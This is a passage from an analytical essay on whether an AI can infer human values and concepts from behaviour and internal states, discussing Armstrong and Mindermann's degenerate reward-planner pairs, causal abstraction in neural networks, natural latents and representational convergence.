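The argument about *c* doesn't show that simplicity favours a degenerate pair. Suppose the shortest compatible pair takes a million bits and *c* is 100, so the degenerate pairs take at most 1,000,100 bits. If the sensible pair is the shortest, a preference for short programs could favour it over each degenerate pair by as much as 2^100 to 1. If the sensible pair takes 1,005,000 bits, the same preference favours each degenerate pair over it by at least 2^4,900 to 1. The outcome therefore depends on the length of the sensible pair, about which Armstrong and Mindermann offer a conjecture supported by three arguments.

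First, a sensible pair must describe people's biases in great detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. To capture our judgements about such biases, a pair has to specify how far each choice falls short of the best one, whereas for the degenerate pairs this shortfall is the same at every step.

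Second, people disagree about what is rational. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and some people changed their minds about the rational answer to a puzzle after hearing an argument. So a sensible pair contains information about the person judging as well as the person acting. Third, people have tried for thousands of years to define rationality, and nobody has found a simple procedure for inferring what people want from their behaviour.

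*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) expresses the point about extra information as an inequality, H(R, p) > H(π), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If we are unsure about a person's reward function R, planner p and policy π, learning R and p gives us more information than learning π whenever different pairs (R, p) can produce the same policy.

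However, a program that contains more information than π needn't be longer than the shortest program for π. The shortest way to list the positions of the planets over a thousand years is probably to state the law of gravity and their starting positions, although the list contains neither. Similarly, if a person's brain computes her choices from something like a store of wants, the shortest program for π may do the same, and reading the split off that program would take only a few more bits. The complexity of her biases doesn't count against this, because any program for π has to reproduce their effects. The inequality doesn't settle the matter either, because it describes average uncertainty over many possible people and doesn't compare two programs for one person.

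The conjecture also seems to threaten physics. We can describe everything that happens with ordinary laws and starting conditions, or with an empty starting state and a single 'law' that lists every event. Yet few people doubt that a preference for simplicity helps physicists find the real laws. A defender of the conjecture can answer that physicists who only want predictions lose nothing by dividing laws from starting conditions in the wrong place, whereas a machine that serves the wrong reward function does harm. Physicists do need the right division to work out what would have happened in other circumstances, but they can often create those circumstances and look. The machine's data already include what the woman would do in all circumstances, so it has no further experiment to run.

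I find the conjecture plausible but much less secure than the result about *c*. Perhaps the best reason to believe it is that brains probably aren't built as a planner attached to a reward function. If the shortest description of a person has dozens of parts, including habits, moods and reflexes, someone still has to decide which of them count as wants. The reversed pair is a problem even if the conjecture is false, because it is always about as short as the sensible one.

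### Assumptions that narrow the choice

People judge each other's wants and mistakes every day, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions, beyond simplicity, about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and compare the need for them to David Hume's claim that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

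Lewis made assumptions of this kind. His principle that people act on their desires excludes the anti-greedy pair and probably the indifferent one. It doesn't exclude the greedy pair, on which a person always gets exactly what she wants. But charity, which he used to rule out Mary's desire for mud, excludes it, since nobody we know wants only to do whatever she was going to do anyway.

An alternative is to assume a particular planner. Knowing a person's planner and policy is not always enough to deduce her preferences, contrary to the claim in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, since the indifferent planner returns the same policy for every reward function. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the planners that researchers most often assume and find that several reward functions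 typically fit the same behaviour even with the planner fixed. They work out exactly how much ambiguity each assumption leaves, and how far a person's real behaviour can depart from it before the method leads to false conclusions about her reward function.

Some irrational planners leave less ambiguity about what they value than a rational one does. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a small grid with a hole and two sources of reward, one larger than the other. A rational expert always goes round the hole to the larger reward, so an observer cannot tell whether the smaller one is worth anything to him. A short-sighted expert heads for the smaller reward whenever it is worth something to him, which reveals that he values it. But an observer can use this only if she knows that the expert is short-sighted.

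According to *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), we can also infer some of a person's values from others, because people value many things as means to other things, as someone might value a flu vaccination for the sake of their health. This lets us infer values even where there is no behaviour to learn from, such as a person's attitude to a catastrophe that has never happened. But the inference has to start from values that we have already identified correctly, and it assumes that people are fairly rational about means and ends.

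Armstrong and Mindermann's own suggestion is to look at how someone reaches a decision. Alice is playing poker with Bob and holds a very strong hand, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice may want money, or she may want Bob to win because she hopes to charm him. In either case she calls. But suppose we could read the program she is running:

- One program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half.
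- The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half.

Both programs give the same action in this hand, but the first is a program for winning money and the second for losing it. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this works only if the variable labelled 'chance of winning' stands for the chance of winning. Nothing in a human brain or a neural network has a label, so we first have to find out what the internal states stand for.

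### Fitting any algorithm to any network

Researchers who look inside neural networks have a test for whether a network is running a proposed algorithm. They look for a correspondence between the network's internal states and the algorithm's variables. The algorithm passes if changing a state in the network has the same effect on the output as changing the matching variable in the algorithm. Researchers call such an algorithm a causal abstraction of the network.

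In one task, the input has four parts, and the right answer is 'yes' if the statements 'the first two parts are equal' and 'the last two parts are equal' are both true or both false. Suppose the first two are equal and the last two aren't, so the answer is 'no'. The experimenter runs the network on a second input whose first two parts differ, copies the state that supposedly records whether they are equal, and pastes it into the first run. Both statements should now count as false, so the network should answer 'yes'. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that produce the expected answer.

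A network usually spreads a piece of information over many neurons. Researchers therefore apply a reversible function, the alignment map, to a layer's activations, and look for each variable in a block of the transformed numbers. Most of them use linear maps, which only rotate or reflect the space of activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens when the map can be any reversible function, however complicated. They proved that an algorithm that solves the network's task is always a causal abstraction of the network, on five conditions:

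- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are;
- different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input;
- in every layer, some activations would produce each possible output;
- the network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps;
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, the second condition lets the map recover the input from the activations, and so the value each of the algorithm's variables should have. The third guarantees that the map can send an edited state to activations that produce the answer the algorithm requires. So the map itself carries out the algorithm's computation, which the paper describes as an extreme form of overfitting. The swaps in the theorem use only values that some input can produce, as is usual in experiments.

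The theorem shows that such maps exist, and experiments show that researchers can often find them by training. In the equality task, Sutter and colleagues used a network with three layers that gave the right answer over 99% of the time. With linear maps, accuracy on the swaps fell substantially in the third layer, which would usually suggest that the network no longer held the variables there in a usable form. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. With the most complex map it exceeded 80% even on a network with random weights, which had learned nothing. (One algorithm, which copies the first part of the input, stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. The researchers blame the limited size of their non-linear maps.)

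They then tried language models from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as 'Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to', where the answer is 'Juana'. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. But non-linear maps fitted the algorithm perfectly to randomly initialised models of every size, although these models do not meet the theorem's fifth condition. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000, but a non-linear map with eight layers fitted the algorithm to it almost perfectly at every step, including the first.

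Linear maps approached perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's. Restricting the maps to linear ones therefore restores much of the test's purpose, since the result again depends on what the network has learned. But justifying the restriction requires assuming that networks store information linearly, when the test was supposed to reveal how they store it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, though some researchers have described non-linear representations in small networks and in a model trained on the board game Othello.

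*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can also mislead, because some of them link causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable the researcher was looking for. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Maps restricted to rotations avoid many such errors but fail to find meaningful representations in harder tasks.

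Another check is to test the map on cases unlike those it learned from, which would expose a map that had memorised its examples. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on some names and tested it on others, its accuracy was low. But even exact agreement under swaps doesn't show which part of the network represents which variable, much as the truth of every sentence doesn't show what 'Billy' refers to. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that if a network and an algorithm agree exactly under matching interventions, the algorithm also agrees with any one-to-one rewriting of the network.

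The theorem places no penalty on complicated maps, so it doesn't show that a preference for simplicity fails. If anything, the experiments support such a preference. As training went on, simpler and simpler maps could fit perfectly, so the length of the shortest adequate map does indicate something about what the network has learned. But the researchers know of no principled way to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy. Lewis had the same difficulty weighing eligibility against fit.

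The result is about concepts, or more exactly the variables in an algorithm, such as the order of two names. It matters indirectly for recovering values, because reading Alice's goal from her program requires knowing which of her internal states is her estimate of her chance of winning.

### Variables that another model must contain

Sutter and colleagues placed almost no restrictions on the map. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, place theirs on the variable and ask when one agent can be sure that a variable in its model has a counterpart in another agent's model. Call the agents Alice and Bob. Both observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and both assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe there. Each explains these observations with a latent variable, one that the agent infers and doesn't observe directly. A latent variable is natural in their sense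 if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Once we know the variable, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂.
- **Redundancy.** X₁ alone is enough to work out the variable, and so is X₂ alone.

Their example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two well-separated portions of the gas. We can estimate the temperature very precisely from either portion, and once we know it, the positions of the molecules in one portion give us almost no help in predicting those in the other. Something similar might hold for 'oak tree', since we can identify an oak from either its leaves or its bark, and knowing that it is an oak explains much of what they have in common.

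Wentworth and Lorell prove that if both agents' latent variables satisfy mediation, Alice can guarantee that hers is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is natural. Naturalness is sufficient because any variable that satisfies mediation must capture whatever X₁ and X₂ have in common. If Alice can work out her variable from either part alone, it is something they have in common, so Bob's variable must determine it. Naturalness is also necessary. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, because X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given X₁. Alice's variable must then be a function of X₁ and, by the same reasoning, of X₂, which is the redundancy condition.

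Suppose a hidden coin shows heads or tails, and two instruments each report it correctly nine times out of ten. The coin satisfies mediation, but neither report is enough to determine how it landed, so it isn't natural. If Alice uses the coin as her latent variable and Bob uses the first report, his model predicts both reports as well as hers does, but his variable matches the coin only 90% of the time. If each instrument instead made a hundred independent reports, either batch would almost certainly be enough to determine how the coin landed, and the coin would be very nearly natural.

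The theorem also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell imagine someone who flips a biased coin 1,000 times, notes whether most flips were heads, and then does the same with another 1,000. The two batches nearly always agree, unless the coin is almost fair. They calculate that someone who has seen the second batch is on average 0.058 bits uncertain about the majority in the first. By the theorem, the coin's bias then determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

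This standard of naturalness is statistical and doesn't depend on the length of a definition, so it needs no base language. If Alice calls her variable's values 'grue' and 'bleen', the variable is as natural as before, and the observations that go with each value show Bob how to translate it. But the two agents must agree on how to divide what they observe. For example, two photographs might show the same bicycle against different backgrounds. If each photograph is one part, the bicycle's colour is a natural variable, since either part shows it. If one part is both pictures of the bicycle and the other is both backgrounds, the colour is no longer a natural variable, since only one part shows it. Wentworth and Lorell usually think of the parts as separate in space or time, which is reasonable, but someone like Crazy Cate could divide the observations differently.

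The guarantee also doesn't apply to many sets of observations, because they have no natural latent variable, even an approximate one. Where it does apply, the theorem shows only that Alice's variable is some function of Bob's, and that function may be too complicated for anyone to find. The theorem also requires the agents to make the same predictions about the parts in question, so it doesn't cover cases in which an AI predicts better than people do.

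Naturalness helps with some of the earlier examples but not others. De Blanc's coin that nobody ever sees isn't natural, which explains why no method based on predictions could translate it. In the diamond vault, every stretch of video may determine whether there seems to be a diamond but not whether there is one, in which case a natural variable in the video would track the appearance of a diamond rather than its presence.

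This result, like that of Sutter and colleagues, is about concepts. It gives a reason to expect that an AI with a good model of gases has a concept like temperature. But a variable can be natural without being something anyone wants, and much of what people value, such as fairness, may not be something that can be learned separately from each of two parts of the world.

### Networks trained separately

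If good models of the same world must share some variables, separately trained networks should resemble each other. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks increasingly do. A network represents each input as a point in a space, and similar inputs usually lie close together. The researchers compared models trained on images with models trained on text and found that, as both get larger, the two kinds of model increasingly place the same items close together. The researchers hypothesise that all such models are converging on one statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's ideal forms.

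*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a proposal by Huh and colleagues that distances in the ideal representation would reflect how often things occur together. If trees appear in 10% of scenes, leaves in 10%, and both in 5%, they occur together five times as often as they would by chance. The representation would record the logarithm of this ratio, about 2.3 bits. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* accepts that different models' representations are alike but rejects this explanation. It objects that Huh and colleagues identify reality with a probability distribution over events, and that representations can't converge to a distribution because a distribution isn't a representation.

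Other critics question the evidence. One common measure of similarity between models counts how many of an item's nearest neighbours in one model's space are also its nearest neighbours in another's. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that better models are more alike only by this measure. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) draws on a technical challenge in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) to suggest that part of the apparent convergence may come from chance correlations, which become more numerous as models grow.

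*The Concept of Representation in ML* also raises Fodor's problem of why 'cow' doesn't mean 'cow or horse on a dark night'. Comparing patterns of similarity can't solve it, because two models might both represent the disjunction. The diamond sensor raises the same difficulty. If diamonds and firing sensors nearly always occur together, they also occur about equally often with everything else, so a representation built from co-occurrence puts them in almost the same place. Two models could then have the same distances between all their representations, and this still wouldn't determine whether either one represents diamonds or firing sensors.

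Convergence is therefore decent evidence that a network trained on enough pictures or text will have something close to the concept 'tree', and weaker evidence about concepts that differ only in rare cases. It is hardly evidence about values, because two machines could represent trees identically while one plants them and the other cuts them down.
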